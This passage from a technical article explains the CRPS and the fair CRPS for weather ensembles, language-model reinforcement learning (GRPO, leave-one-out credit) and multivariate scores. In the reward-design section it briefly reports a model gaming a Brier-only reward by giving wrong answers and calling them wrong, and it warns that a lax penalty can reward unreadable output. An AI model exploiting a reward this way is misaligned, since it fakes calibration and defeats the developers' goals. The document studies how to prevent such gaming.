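| Members used for fitting | Fair score at that size | Fair score with unlimited members | Spread-error ratio | Variance ratio | Variance ratio, ordinary formula |
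|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.725 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.573 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 0.565 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

With three members, the correction lowers the fair score from 0.564 to 0.446, which is better than any real forecast can achieve. Given the signal, the distribution of a single corrected member has a CRPS of 0.665. The fair score is 0.219 lower, and this gap is ½Δ. The members are dependent because their deviations from their own mean must sum to zero, so when one member is far above the mean, the others tend to be below it. Multiplying these deviations by 2.37 gives the members a correlation of −0.43 once the signal is known.

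In a very large ensemble, the mean barely depends on any one member, so the dependence disappears. But the excessive spread remains, and the score rises to 0.725, much worse than without the correction. With only two members, the fair score keeps falling towards zero as c grows and never reaches a minimum, which pushes the members apart without limit, as in the −100 and 100 example.

With three members, minimising the ordinary score reduces the total variance to 0.69 of the true variance, because b pulls every forecast towards the long-term average. The spread-error ratio does not reveal this loss, because it stays at exactly one for every ensemble size.

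The variance ratio is further from 1 when the signal is weaker relative to the noise. With ten members and a signal whose standard deviation is three times the noise's, the ratio is 0.98 under the ordinary formula and 1.03 under the fair one. If the signal's standard deviation is half the noise's, the ratios are 0.84 and 1.21. The spread-error ratio under the fair formula is 1.24 in both cases. Roberts considers the ordinary formula a justifiable compromise for highly predictable quantities if no method that enforces reliability is available, but sees no good compromise when the signal is weak, as it often is in forecasts several weeks ahead.

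### Attention across members

Neural networks can introduce the same dependence. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) presents PoET, a network that corrects ensemble members using *attention*. It updates each member with a weighted combination of the members, computing the weights from the members themselves, and can process any number of members. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trained PoET on 11-member forecasts and applied it to 51-member ones, which improved the CRPS of temperature forecasts up to four days ahead by about 20%.

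They trained on the CRPS of a normal distribution for temperature and the ordinary ensemble formula for precipitation, not on the fair formula. Roberts trained the same kind of network on the fair formula to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead. Roberts used nine-member forecasts for 1959 to 2017 for training and data from 2018 to 2023 for evaluation. One version was trained on all nine members, and the other on a random three in each batch.

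On the held-out years, both versions had better fair scores than the uncorrected forecasts. But the version trained on nine members had a spread about 20% larger than its error. The version trained on three members had a much lower score, but its spread-error ratio was 2.8, and its spread and error were both about ten times those of the uncorrected forecasts.

These ratios are close to what the linear correction would give. Its spread-error ratio under the fair formula is √(N(N + 1)/((N − 1)(N − 2))), or 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three, regardless of the strength of the signal and the noise. The ratios are probably similar because PoET's attention step adds to each member a weighted sum of the members' deviations from the ensemble mean, so each corrected member depends on that mean, as it does in the linear correction.

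Fair scores on held-out data did not reveal the fault, because those forecasts also had nine members and the dependence lowered their scores in the same way. The fault became visible when Roberts applied the network trained on nine members to 100-member forecasts. Much of the improvement remained, because the network had corrected real errors in average temperature, especially over land. To exclude this effect, Roberts also scored *anomalies*, departures from the average for the time of year, calculated separately for forecasts and observations. With nine members, the corrected anomalies appeared significantly better than the uncorrected ones in weeks two to six, but with 100 members they appeared worse.

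The 100-member comparison covers only 24 start dates, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the linear example, where a correction fitted on ten members improves the fair score from 0.564 to 0.556 with ten members but worsens it to 0.573 with unlimited members.

Attention across members can still be useful in practice. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, trained PoET on 10-member forecasts and applied it to 100-member forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Probabilities calculated from all 100 PoET members were more skilful than those from the raw ensemble. A second correction, applied to the probabilities, improved their skill by a further 5–7% for temperature and 15–23% for air pressure. The corrected PoET forecasts formed part of a system that won every category of an ECMWF competition in autumn 2025.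 Correcting the probabilities can remove excess spread as well as bias, so these results are compatible with Roberts's.

### Correcting each member separately

Roberts removed the dependence by applying attention across lead times instead of across members. The revised network can use all six weeks of a member's forecast to correct any one week, but no information passes between members. The members therefore remain independent given the initial state of the atmosphere, and the fair score is valid again.

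The revised network gave nearly the same results whether it was trained on three members or nine, and whether Roberts applied it to nine members or 100. Its spread-error and variance ratios for anomalies were close to one. The network with attention across members had a slightly better fair score on nine-member forecasts, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked it even though it was unreliable.

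The drawback of this repair is that the network must correct the ensemble's mean and spread without seeing the ensemble. Most of the repair's benefit came from removing bias. It improved the anomalies only slightly, and first-week anomalies were slightly worse than without correction, probably because the network had partly overfitted the training data. Roberts presents the repair as a proof of concept rather than a method ready for operational use.

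For a linear correction, one can instead choose the coefficients that make both ratios equal to one, after allowing for ensemble size. In the Gaussian example, this gives the correct values, b = c = 1. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used a linear correction with coefficients chosen to satisfy similar conditions as their benchmark. They also tried fitting it by minimising the CRPS on part of their data, which took about a thousand times as much computation and did not improve the scores.

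A model can also read the whole ensemble safely if it draws its output members independently, using fresh noise. In the Gaussian example with three raw members, the best forecast given their mean is a normal distribution centred on 0.75 times that mean, with variance 1.25. Independent draws from it have an average fair score of 0.631, the best possible given only those three members. The output members all share the mean as an input, but the noise that separates them is independent. Weather models that generate their own ensembles often meet this condition by design. ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS, which Guan and colleagues describe, trains on the fair CRPS with four members, each produced with independently sampled noise.

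### Testing at another ensemble size

If members are independent, their expected fair score is the same for any ensemble size. One can therefore test for dependence by running the model on the same cases with different numbers of members and comparing the average fair scores. A clear difference means the members are sharing information. If the score gets worse as members are added, the results from small ensembles are too optimistic.

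This doesn't require a larger ensemble than the one used in training. In the Gaussian example, the correction fitted on ten members has a fair score of 0.538 when applied to five members, 0.556 with ten and 0.571 with 100. The five members must be selected before the correction is applied. Correcting all ten and then scoring a random five would give the same expected fair score as scoring all ten, because that score depends only on the distances between pairs of members and between members and the outcome, which are the same on average in a random subset.

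Zamo and Naveau saw this contrast in wind forecasts for a location in France. The raw Canadian ensemble's yearly average fair score stayed almost the same as they increased the number of members from a few to all 21. The score of a post-processed version that produced quantiles rose slowly as they requested more quantiles.

The test misses dependence that is equally strong at every ensemble size, such as a random error shared by all the members. The spread-error and variance ratios are therefore worth checking too, using held-out data and the number of members that users will receive. Both are best calculated separately for each location or type of situation, because too much spread in one place can cancel too little in another. A global ratio can also hide local improvement. In Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' precipitation forecasts, PoET seemed to make the global spread-error ratio worse,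 even though it reduced the ratio's average distance from one at individual locations.

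## Using the CRPS as a reinforcement-learning reward

When a language model samples several answers to the same question, the answers are independent given that question, so the fair CRPS scores them correctly. Developers train on that score with the policy gradient described in the first section, which avoids differentiating through the text.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of rollouts, and each receives a reward. GRPO computes a rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

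How to apply the CRPS depends on whether each rollout states a whole distribution or a single number.

### Rollouts that state a distribution

If each rollout states a distribution, we can use the negative CRPS of that distribution as its reward. The CRPS is a proper score, so stating the true probabilities maximizes the expected reward.

A model gains nothing from varying its answers under this reward. Suppose the rollouts give distributions F₁, …, F_K with average F̄. At every threshold, the mean squared gap between the Fₖ and the step function at the outcome equals the squared gap for F̄ plus the variance of the Fₖ. The average CRPS of the rollouts is therefore the CRPS of F̄ plus a penalty for disagreement. Training reduces the disagreement, and a user can remove the rest by averaging several rollouts.

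In the program-speed task described in the first section, Khan and colleagues used a reward of 1 minus the CRPS, plus a bonus of 1 for predicting the correct range. The bonus preserves the incentive to be honest. The predicted range is the one with the highest stated probability, so an honest forecaster predicts the range it thinks most likely to be correct and earn the bonus.

They trained the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the bonus alone, with the bonus and the CRPS, and with the bonus and a Brier score that treats the eight ranges as unordered. They measured *calibration error* on 480 held-out programs by sorting the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct predictions. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.441. Training reduced it by 0.031 with the bonus alone, 0.025 with the CRPS added and 0.106 with the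 Brier score added.

Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS to rank programs better because it gives credit for near misses. Instead, the model trained with the Brier score recovered 2.1 percentage points more of the best available speedup than the untrained model, and the one trained with the CRPS recovered 1.1 points less. The untrained model's figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three repeats. These differences are therefore weak evidence about ranking, but the difference in calibration is much larger than the noise.

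One possible cause, which they don't test, is that the CRPS reward is smaller than the Brier reward. Their CRPS averages over seven thresholds, so a forecast that puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one loses 1 under the Brier score but only 1/7 under the CRPS. Moving half of that probability to the correct range gains 0.75 under the Brier score and 0.11 under the CRPS. The bonus is worth 1 in both cases, so it probably outweighed the CRPS. A fair comparison would give the CRPS a larger weight.

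A model that forecasts whether its own answer is right also needs a reward for correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small model that solved mathematics problems and stated its confidence. Training it with the Brier reward alone reduced its accuracy from 11% to 0.1% and its calibration error from 0.45 to 0.006. A model can get a nearly perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers and saying that they are wrong. Rewarding only correctness doesn't penalise guessing, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains accuracy and confidence together. Khan and colleagues' model couldn't change how fast the programs ran, so the CRPS alone would have been a safe reward there.

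### Rollouts that state one number

Language models often answer a numerical question with a single number, and the variation between rollouts then serves as the predictive distribution. Rewarding each number x with its own negative absolute error, −|x − y|, collapses this distribution, because the median of the outcomes has the highest expected reward and training moves every rollout there. A squared-error reward moves them all to the mean.

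To reward the distribution, we have to score the group as a whole. But we also have to credit each rollout separately, because if they all receive the group's score, their rewards are equal and subtracting the mean reward, as GRPO does, makes every advantage zero.

Park and colleagues call their solution *Distribution-Aware Reward*. They compute R, the negative of the ordinary CRPS, for the group of K rollouts, then remove rollout k and score the others the same way to get R₋ₖ. Rollout k's credit is R − R₋ₖ, the amount by which including it improves the score.

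For predictions of 3, 4 and 8 and an outcome of 5, the full group's CRPS is 0.889. Removing the 3 would raise it to 1, so the 3 gets a credit of 0.11. Removing either the 4 or the 8 would raise it to 1.25, so each of those gets a credit of 0.36. The table also shows the squared-error reward and the credits under the fair formula.

| Prediction | Squared-error reward, minus group mean | Ordinary credit | Ordinary credit, minus group mean | Fair credit |
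|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −4.33 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The squared-error reward makes 8 less likely because it is the furthest from the outcome. Both kinds of credit make 8 more likely because it is the only prediction above the outcome. The two kinds of credit disagree about the 4. Under the fair formula, any pair on opposite sides of the outcome scores zero, so removing the 4 would improve the group's score, even though it is the closest prediction. Fair scores are noisy for small groups, and this is an extreme case. In larger groups, each rollout has less influence on the score, and the two formulas give similar credits.

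### Why removing a rollout adds no bias

Subtracting R₋ₖ reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient of R unchanged, even though R₋ₖ depends on the other rollouts. With those rollouts held fixed, R₋ₖ is the same for every answer the model might have given as rollout k, so subtracting it changes the reward of every possible answer by the same amount. The average of R₋ₖ ∇log π(zₖ) over the possible answers zₖ is then R₋ₖ times the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Park and colleagues give this argument in an appendix.

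GRPO then subtracts the group's mean credit. The full group's score R is part of every credit, so it cancels, and the advantage before division is the average of all the R₋ⱼ minus R₋ₖ. As before, the R₋ₖ term has no effect on average. The remaining term is the average score of the groups with one rollout missing, so training with twelve rollouts follows the expected gradient of the score for eleven.

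This matters only slightly. The ordinary formula favours members that are too close together, a bias the fair formula doesn't have. In the normal example from the section on finite ensembles, the spread that scores best under the ordinary formula is 0.85 times the correct one for twelve members and 0.84 times for eleven.

### Results for Distribution-Aware Reward

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to predict the running time of GPU programs, the memory use of Python programs and three properties of molecules. They sampled twelve rollouts per question in training and 32 answers per question at test time, using the mean of the 32 as the point forecast.

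| Task and measure | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Hydration energy, typical error (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Fat solubility, typical error (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
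| Water solubility, typical error (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |

The last difference isn't statistically significant, but the other four are. Point forecasts may improve because averaging the rollouts partly cancels errors on opposite sides of the outcome. The extra computation takes only 83 milliseconds in a 208-second training step.

Averaged over the five tasks, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by 0.03 with the CRPS reward, 0.15 with supervised training and 0.42 with the squared-error reward. Park and colleagues applied the same correction to every method's variance before measuring coverage. The comparison is therefore fair, but the 0.03 is little evidence of whether the original spread was right.

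Other figures suggest that the spread of the rollouts was too small on the running-time task. If an outcome were drawn from the same distribution as twelve rollouts, it would be the lowest or highest of the thirteen values 2 times in 13, so it would fall between the lowest and highest rollouts 85% of the time. Distribution-Aware Reward raised this bracket rate from 37.7% to 53.6%, still below 85%. The CRPS was also worse on this task than after supervised training (0.339 against 0.307), although it was better on the other four. The standard deviation of the rollouts was 0.005 milliseconds, against 0.014 after supervised training.

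Park and colleagues consider this specific to the dataset and caused by a few difficult programs. Without the worst 2% of examples, their method was slightly better. But a forecast that is too narrow causes most of its harm on such examples, so excluding them hides the problem.

Several parts of the design could have made the rollouts too narrow. The ordinary formula explains some of it, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains more, as shown below. Reusing the data may also have contributed. A full run of 300 steps with 256 questions each would go through the 6,000 training programs about thirteen times, so the model could learn individual answers and become overconfident about new programs.

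Park and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by replacing them one at a time. On the running-time task, the full method reached a rank correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the squared-error reward. Replacing leave-one-out credit with a group-mean calculation lowered the correlation to 0.62, and replacing the CRPS with a log score lowered it to 0.63. The correlation rose from 0.59 with four rollouts to 0.65 with eight and 0.66 with twelve, then stayed at 0.66 with 24.

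They also compared their method with a *value head*, a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of the question as input and outputs a number or a distribution. Training a value head on the CRPS of a normal distribution gave a correlation of only 0.58. This isn't evidence against the CRPS as a loss, because the language model was frozen in the value-head baseline, while reinforcement learning could change all of it. The value head trained on the CRPS did better than the one trained on squared error on all five tasks, and much better on the running-time task (0.58 against 0.23).

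### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts all questions on a common scale. This is convenient because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it let Park and colleagues use the same settings for outcomes measured in milliseconds, bytes and kilocalories. But the divisor depends on the outcome, and such a divisor can make a proper score improper, as the section on expected rewards showed.

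Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and two rollouts state probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. For yes/no events the CRPS is the Brier score, so their rewards are −0.09 and −0.01 if the event happens, and −0.49 and −0.81 if it doesn't. Subtracting the group mean gives the 0.9 rollout an advantage of 0.04 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly favours the 0.7 rollout.

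If the advantages are then divided by the standard deviation, with two rollouts they are always +1 and −1. The 0.9 forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens, so its expected advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours the wrong forecast. Between 0.9 and 0.99, it would favour 0.99. The division removes the size of the gains and losses and keeps only their sign. Larger groups behave in nearly the same way when the stated probabilities are close together, so the model drifts towards certainty in whichever result is more likely. Replacing the Brier score with another proper score doesn't help, because with two rollouts the advantages would be the same.

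The same division makes a group of single numbers too narrow. When the outcome falls in the middle of the rollouts, their credits are similar, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges them. The credits differ more when the outcome falls far outside, and the division then shrinks them. Surprising outcomes, which should widen the forecast, therefore count for too little. For a standard normal outcome and a large group of normal rollouts with the right mean, I calculate that the expected change in spread is zero at roughly 0.65 times the correct spread. The model's 90% intervals would then contain about 71% of outcomes. Switching to the fair formula wouldn't fix this, because in a large group the two formulas agree.

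The usual remedy is to still subtract the mean but skip the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. To put tasks on a common scale, a developer can divide by a constant fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of the training outcomes. Dividing by a fixed constant doesn't change which forecast has the best expected reward.

### The KL penalty

GRPO usually also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model before training. The penalty keeps the text readable and limits sudden changes, but it also pulls the forecasts towards the reference model's.

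With a penalty of weight β on the whole output, the best policy gives each output its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model's stated probabilities for an event are roughly normal around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true probability is 0.2. Under the Brier reward with β = 0.02, the trained model's forecasts would average 0.30, halfway between the reference mean and the true probability. With β = 0.001, they would average 0.21.

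The effect of β depends on the units of the reward. If the CRPS is in milliseconds, converting it to microseconds multiplies the reward by a thousand and makes the penalty a thousand times weaker relative to it. Park and colleagues kept β at 0.001 for all their tasks, which worked because the division had already removed the units. A developer who drops the division therefore has to choose a new β or drop the penalty too.

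### Five proper scores on yes/no questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of reinforcement learning on real events. Its 14-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as o1, a leading model at the time, and much better calibrated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the choice of score matters by training GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and testing it on 965 others. The model read articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned, and stated a probability.

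They used Dr. GRPO with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each question's rewards because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample. They dropped the penalty because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the starting model, and without it the model was trained only to maximise the proper score.

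Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which gives more weight to errors in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5. The last column shows the chance that an event that happened had been given a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
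|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting that frequency would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training on the Brier score raised the model's advantage over this baseline from 0.018 to 0.039. The 95% interval for that increase is 0.012 to 0.031, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

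All five scores have the same optimal forecast, but they differ in how strongly they push the model towards it. The push from a stated probability p towards the outcome is proportional to the error times a weight that depends on p. Under Beta(8,8), the weight at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the weight at 0.5. Most of these events were unlikely, so the reward did little to correct errors in their probabilities, which probably explains the model's poor calibration.

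The small difference between the log and Brier rewards did not persist when training was repeated. Over three training runs each, the log-trained models averaged a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, but one of the three was no better calibrated than the Brier-trained models. The ordering measure averaged 0.7395 for both.

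Some of the gain did not require reinforcement learning. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, less noise and more information. For both the log and Brier rewards, about three fifths of the estimated improvement came from reducing bias in the general level of the probabilities, which simply recalibrating the original model could also do. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns more generally that training may get credit for correcting distortions that a simpler calibrator could fix. The natural baseline is therefore the recalibrated original model.

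Pooling rollouts also helped, as expected from the penalty for disagreement. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the untrained model's from 0.1861 to 0.1788.

### One noisy outcome per question

Reinforcement learning on a proper score can also damage calibration. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state the probability of winning at each point in an American football game. They say that rewarding it on the actual result failed because a single result is a very noisy measure of a probability and because the updates corrupted the written reasoning that preceded the forecast.

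The earlier pair of forecasts shows how severe the noise is. The forecast of 0.7 scores better than the forecast of 0.9 by 0.04 on average, but the difference on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.18. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 80 independent outcomes. Every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays may contain only a few dozen independent outcomes.

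Noise alone doesn't bias the gradient, because under a proper score the updates from wins and losses cancel on average when the forecast equals the true probability. Turtel and colleagues also trained a model on single outcomes, with written reasoning, and its calibration improved. Their 200 steps of 32 questions used 6,400 questions, fewer than the training set contained, so the model had little chance to memorise results. Noise becomes harmful when the model sees the same outcomes repeatedly or there are too few of them.

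Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result with the *empirical win rate*, the share of past games won from a similar situation. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer directly or masked the gradient so that updates affected only the final forecast. When it answered directly, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger model that hadn't been trained this way.

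Scoring forecasts against the win rate has a drawback, because the win rate itself then earns the highest reward. If the definition of a similar situation leaves out an injury to a key player, a model that takes the injury into account loses reward for doing so. A simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to reproduce such estimates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that win rates from small groups of similar cases are still noisy.

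For a numerical quantity, the equivalent is to average the CRPS over the outcomes of similar past cases. The reward then equals the negative Cramér distance between the forecast and the distribution of those outcomes, plus a constant. This averaging is most useful when there are many similar cases and the forecaster has little information beyond what was used to group them.

In a separate test on water solubility, Park and colleagues found that a version trained to reason in writing before answering had a typical error of 1.01, against 0.73 for one that answered directly. The reasoning version's answers also varied less. The test covered only one small model on one task, so it doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general.

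### Direct training and event rewards in a weather model

*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* fine-tuned the same pretrained weather model in two separate ways. One minimised the fair CRPS directly with two ensemble members, using the approximate gradient from the first section. The other used GRPO with a reward for forecasts of extreme events, which has no usable gradient.

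Direct training improved the fair CRPS by 5.6% at a lead time of five days and 2.2% at fifteen days. The training used 500 updates on one-day forecasts, followed by 625 on two-day forecasts. The ensemble mean also became more accurate at every lead time reported.

For the event rewards, the developers scored each simulated forecast by its *critical success index*, the number of correctly predicted events divided by the number of events that were predicted, observed or both. The average index rose from 0.177 to 0.182 for hot and cold spells on land, and from 0.556 to 0.560 for unusually warm seas. The typical error of individual members across all weather variables grew by about 1%. This error grows when members become more spread out or less accurate, so the increase doesn't establish that the ensemble as a whole got worse.

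An event reward of this kind scores each member separately, like the absolute error of a single number. It doesn't reward the model for producing the right variety of forecasts, so with enough training the members could all move towards the forecast with the best expected index. Here, the KL penalty and the short training of 100 updates limited this movement.

The developers also tried a more precise way of assigning credit. Their simulated forecasts shared the first days and then branched, so comparing two branches showed which later choices had helped. On both tasks, this improved results more than twice as much as ordinary GRPO did. It could also help with a CRPS reward for long forecasts, but branches that share a beginning are not independent, so the fair formula would need independent trees.

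### Unreadable answers

A rollout that contains no readable forecast must get a reward no higher than the worst valid forecast would get. If the reward is the negative CRPS, returning zero for these rollouts is a mistake, because zero is the best possible reward and the model will learn to produce output with no readable forecast.

The reward for an unreadable answer is easy to choose when the score is bounded. Khan and colleagues give it zero, the same as the worst valid forecast. Turtel and colleagues give it −1 when they use the Brier score. The log score has no lower limit, so they first restrict probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the loss to about 6.9, and then give an unreadable answer −8.

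The CRPS of an unbounded quantity has no worst value, so a fixed penalty for unreadable answers can be milder than the expected loss from an honest forecast. If the penalty is −5 and an honest forecast's expected reward is −8, the model does better by giving an unreadable answer. To prevent this, one can limit the range of valid answers or give unreadable rollouts the lowest reward in the batch, as Park and colleagues do for their squared-error baseline.

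A very large penalty causes a different problem by making the small differences between readable forecasts hardly matter. If seven rollouts score about −0.1 and an unreadable one gets −1, the seven all receive an advantage of about 0.11. This is harmless when unreadable answers are rare, as in Turtel and colleagues' study, where they never exceeded 0.27%. If they are common, it is better to teach the format first with supervised examples.

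When each rollout is a single number, an unreadable rollout also leaves the group with fewer members. The ordinary formula gives a smaller group a worse expected score even when the forecast is no worse, which the fair formula avoids.

### The choices in order

Training on the CRPS as a loss is simpler than reinforcement learning and usually less noisy if the model's distribution is available from its token probabilities or a gradient can pass through its samples. Reinforcement learning is the better choice when the model writes out its reasoning before forecasting or when part of the reward has no gradient.

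The model can answer with a full distribution or a single number. A stated distribution gives the user a complete forecast from one rollout, which matters if each rollout contains thousands of tokens of reasoning. Single numbers suit short responses, because the user has to sample many of them to build a forecast. Park and colleagues' direct answers averaged seven tokens, so 32 of them use fewer tokens than one paragraph. The user must sample single numbers at the temperature used in training, because a different temperature changes the forecast.

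When the model states a distribution, the reward is the negative CRPS of that distribution. When each rollout gives a single number, the fair formula with leave-one-out credit and at least eight rollouts is a sensible starting point, although Park and colleagues tested only the ordinary formula. In either case, the developer should subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, scale the reward by a fixed constant, and start with no KL penalty or a very small one. The penalty for unreadable answers should be set according to that scale.

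The training data should contain many independent outcomes, each used only a few times, and none that could have leaked to the model (a later section covers leaked answers). If the model answers with single numbers, the bracket rate on held-out questions should stay near (K − 1)/(K + 1) for K rollouts, and a falling rate is an early warning that the answers are becoming too narrow or biased. If it states distributions instead, the coverage of their intervals gives the same warning.

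## Forecasting many places and variables at once

The CRPS scores a forecast of one number, but a weather map contains many. Google DeepMind's FGN predicts 87 million numbers at every six-hour step. Developers usually compute the CRPS separately for each place and variable and train on the average. That average is best when the forecast distribution for each number is right, but it doesn't depend on how the numbers vary together.

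### Two towns

Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain tomorrow, enough to cause a flood, and will otherwise stay dry. Any storm would hit both, so either both flood or neither does. One forecaster knows this, while another also gives each town a 10% chance but treats the towns as independent.

Both forecasters issue the same distribution for each town, so they get the same CRPS for every outcome, and more data won't separate them. A town that stays dry contributes 0.5 mm and a town that floods contributes 40.5 mm, for an expected score of 4.5 mm per town. But the first forecaster puts the chance that both towns flood at 10%, and the second puts it at 1%. An emergency service with enough boats for one town would plan very differently in the two cases.

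The CRPS averaged over places also can't distinguish a smooth map from a rough one if the distribution at each place is right. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated this in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, using sine waves with random starting points. At any one place, such a wave has the same distribution of heights whatever its wavelength. They generated outcomes with one wavelength and eight-member ensembles with others, repeating this 4,000 times, and the fair CRPS was the same for every wavelength.

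### Scores for several numbers at once

The *energy score* extends the CRPS to a whole set of numbers by replacing absolute differences with distances between sets:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of outcomes at all places, X and X′ are independent draws of the whole list from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. With a single place, the score is the CRPS.

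The *variogram score* looks only at differences between places:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The sum runs over pairs of places, wᵢⱼ is the weight of a pair, and p is a power, often 0.5. For each pair, the score compares the observed difference with the average difference in the forecast.

The table gives these scores for the two towns, along with the CRPS of their total rainfall and of the difference in rainfall between them. The last column is for a forecaster who is certain that both towns will get 50 mm.

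| Average score (mm) | Correct forecast | Towns independent | 50 mm in both, for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, averaged over towns | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Energy score | 6.36 | 6.84 | 63.6 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 0 | 1.62 | 0 |
| CRPS of the total | 9 | 9.81 | 90 |
| CRPS of the difference | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The energy score detects both wrong forecasts. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so any error in the dependence makes its expected value worse, but the penalty can be tiny when there are many places. Suppose a region contains pairs of towns, the two towns in a pair always get the same normally distributed amount, and different pairs are independent. A forecaster who treats all the towns as independent has an expected energy score about 7% higher than the correct forecast's with one pair, but only 0.06% higher with a hundred. With a hundred pairs, the distance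 between two maps is a sum over so many places that it hardly depends on which of them vary together. The forecaster's expected CRPS for each pair's total, averaged over pairs, would be 2.5% higher than the correct forecast's regardless of the number of pairs.

The variogram score clearly separates the correct forecast from the independent one, but it gives a perfect score to the forecaster who is certain of a flood. The formula uses only the sizes of the differences between places, so the score stays the same if a forecast adds the same error everywhere or reverses which of two places is wetter. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it needs to be combined with a score, such as the CRPS, that checks the values themselves.

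### Why squared-error training blurs the map

Despite this limitation, training on the CRPS produces realistic weather maps, partly because it removes a strong incentive to produce unrealistic ones.

Early AI weather models produced a single forecast and learned by minimising squared error. A storm forecast in the wrong place then incurs a *double penalty*, once where it was forecast and again where it occurred. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in exactly one of ten districts, each equally likely. The table gives the average squared error of a single map and the average CRPS of a large ensemble of such maps, both per district.

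| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One storm per map, in a random district | 72 | 1.8 |
| 2 m/s everywhere | 36 | 3.6 |
| No storm | 40 | 2.0 |
| Each district separately given a 10% chance of a storm | 72 | 1.8 |

Squared error is lowest for the map with 2 m/s everywhere, which shows weather that can't happen. The CRPS is lowest for an ensemble of maps with real storms in them. Each map usually has its storm in the wrong district, but the reward for spread makes up for this. The CRPS prevents blurring but doesn't ensure that each map shows possible weather. The ensemble in the last row has the same CRPS, although only 39% of its maps contain exactly one storm.

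ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, which introduced the almost fair CRPS, shows the effect on blurring. Lang and colleagues kept most of the design of an earlier model, AIFS, which was trained on squared error. To make the model produce different members, they fed separate random numbers into every point of its internal grid at every step. A small network uses these numbers to adjust the model's *normalisation layers*, which rescale the signals passing through it. The coarser version had a grid spacing of about 110 km and the finer one about 30 km.

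AIFS's wind maps lost fine detail between one and ten days ahead, while those from members of AIFS-CRPS did not visibly blur. Over eight months of 2024, AIFS-CRPS also scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables, typically by 5–20%.

### Joint structure from separate scores

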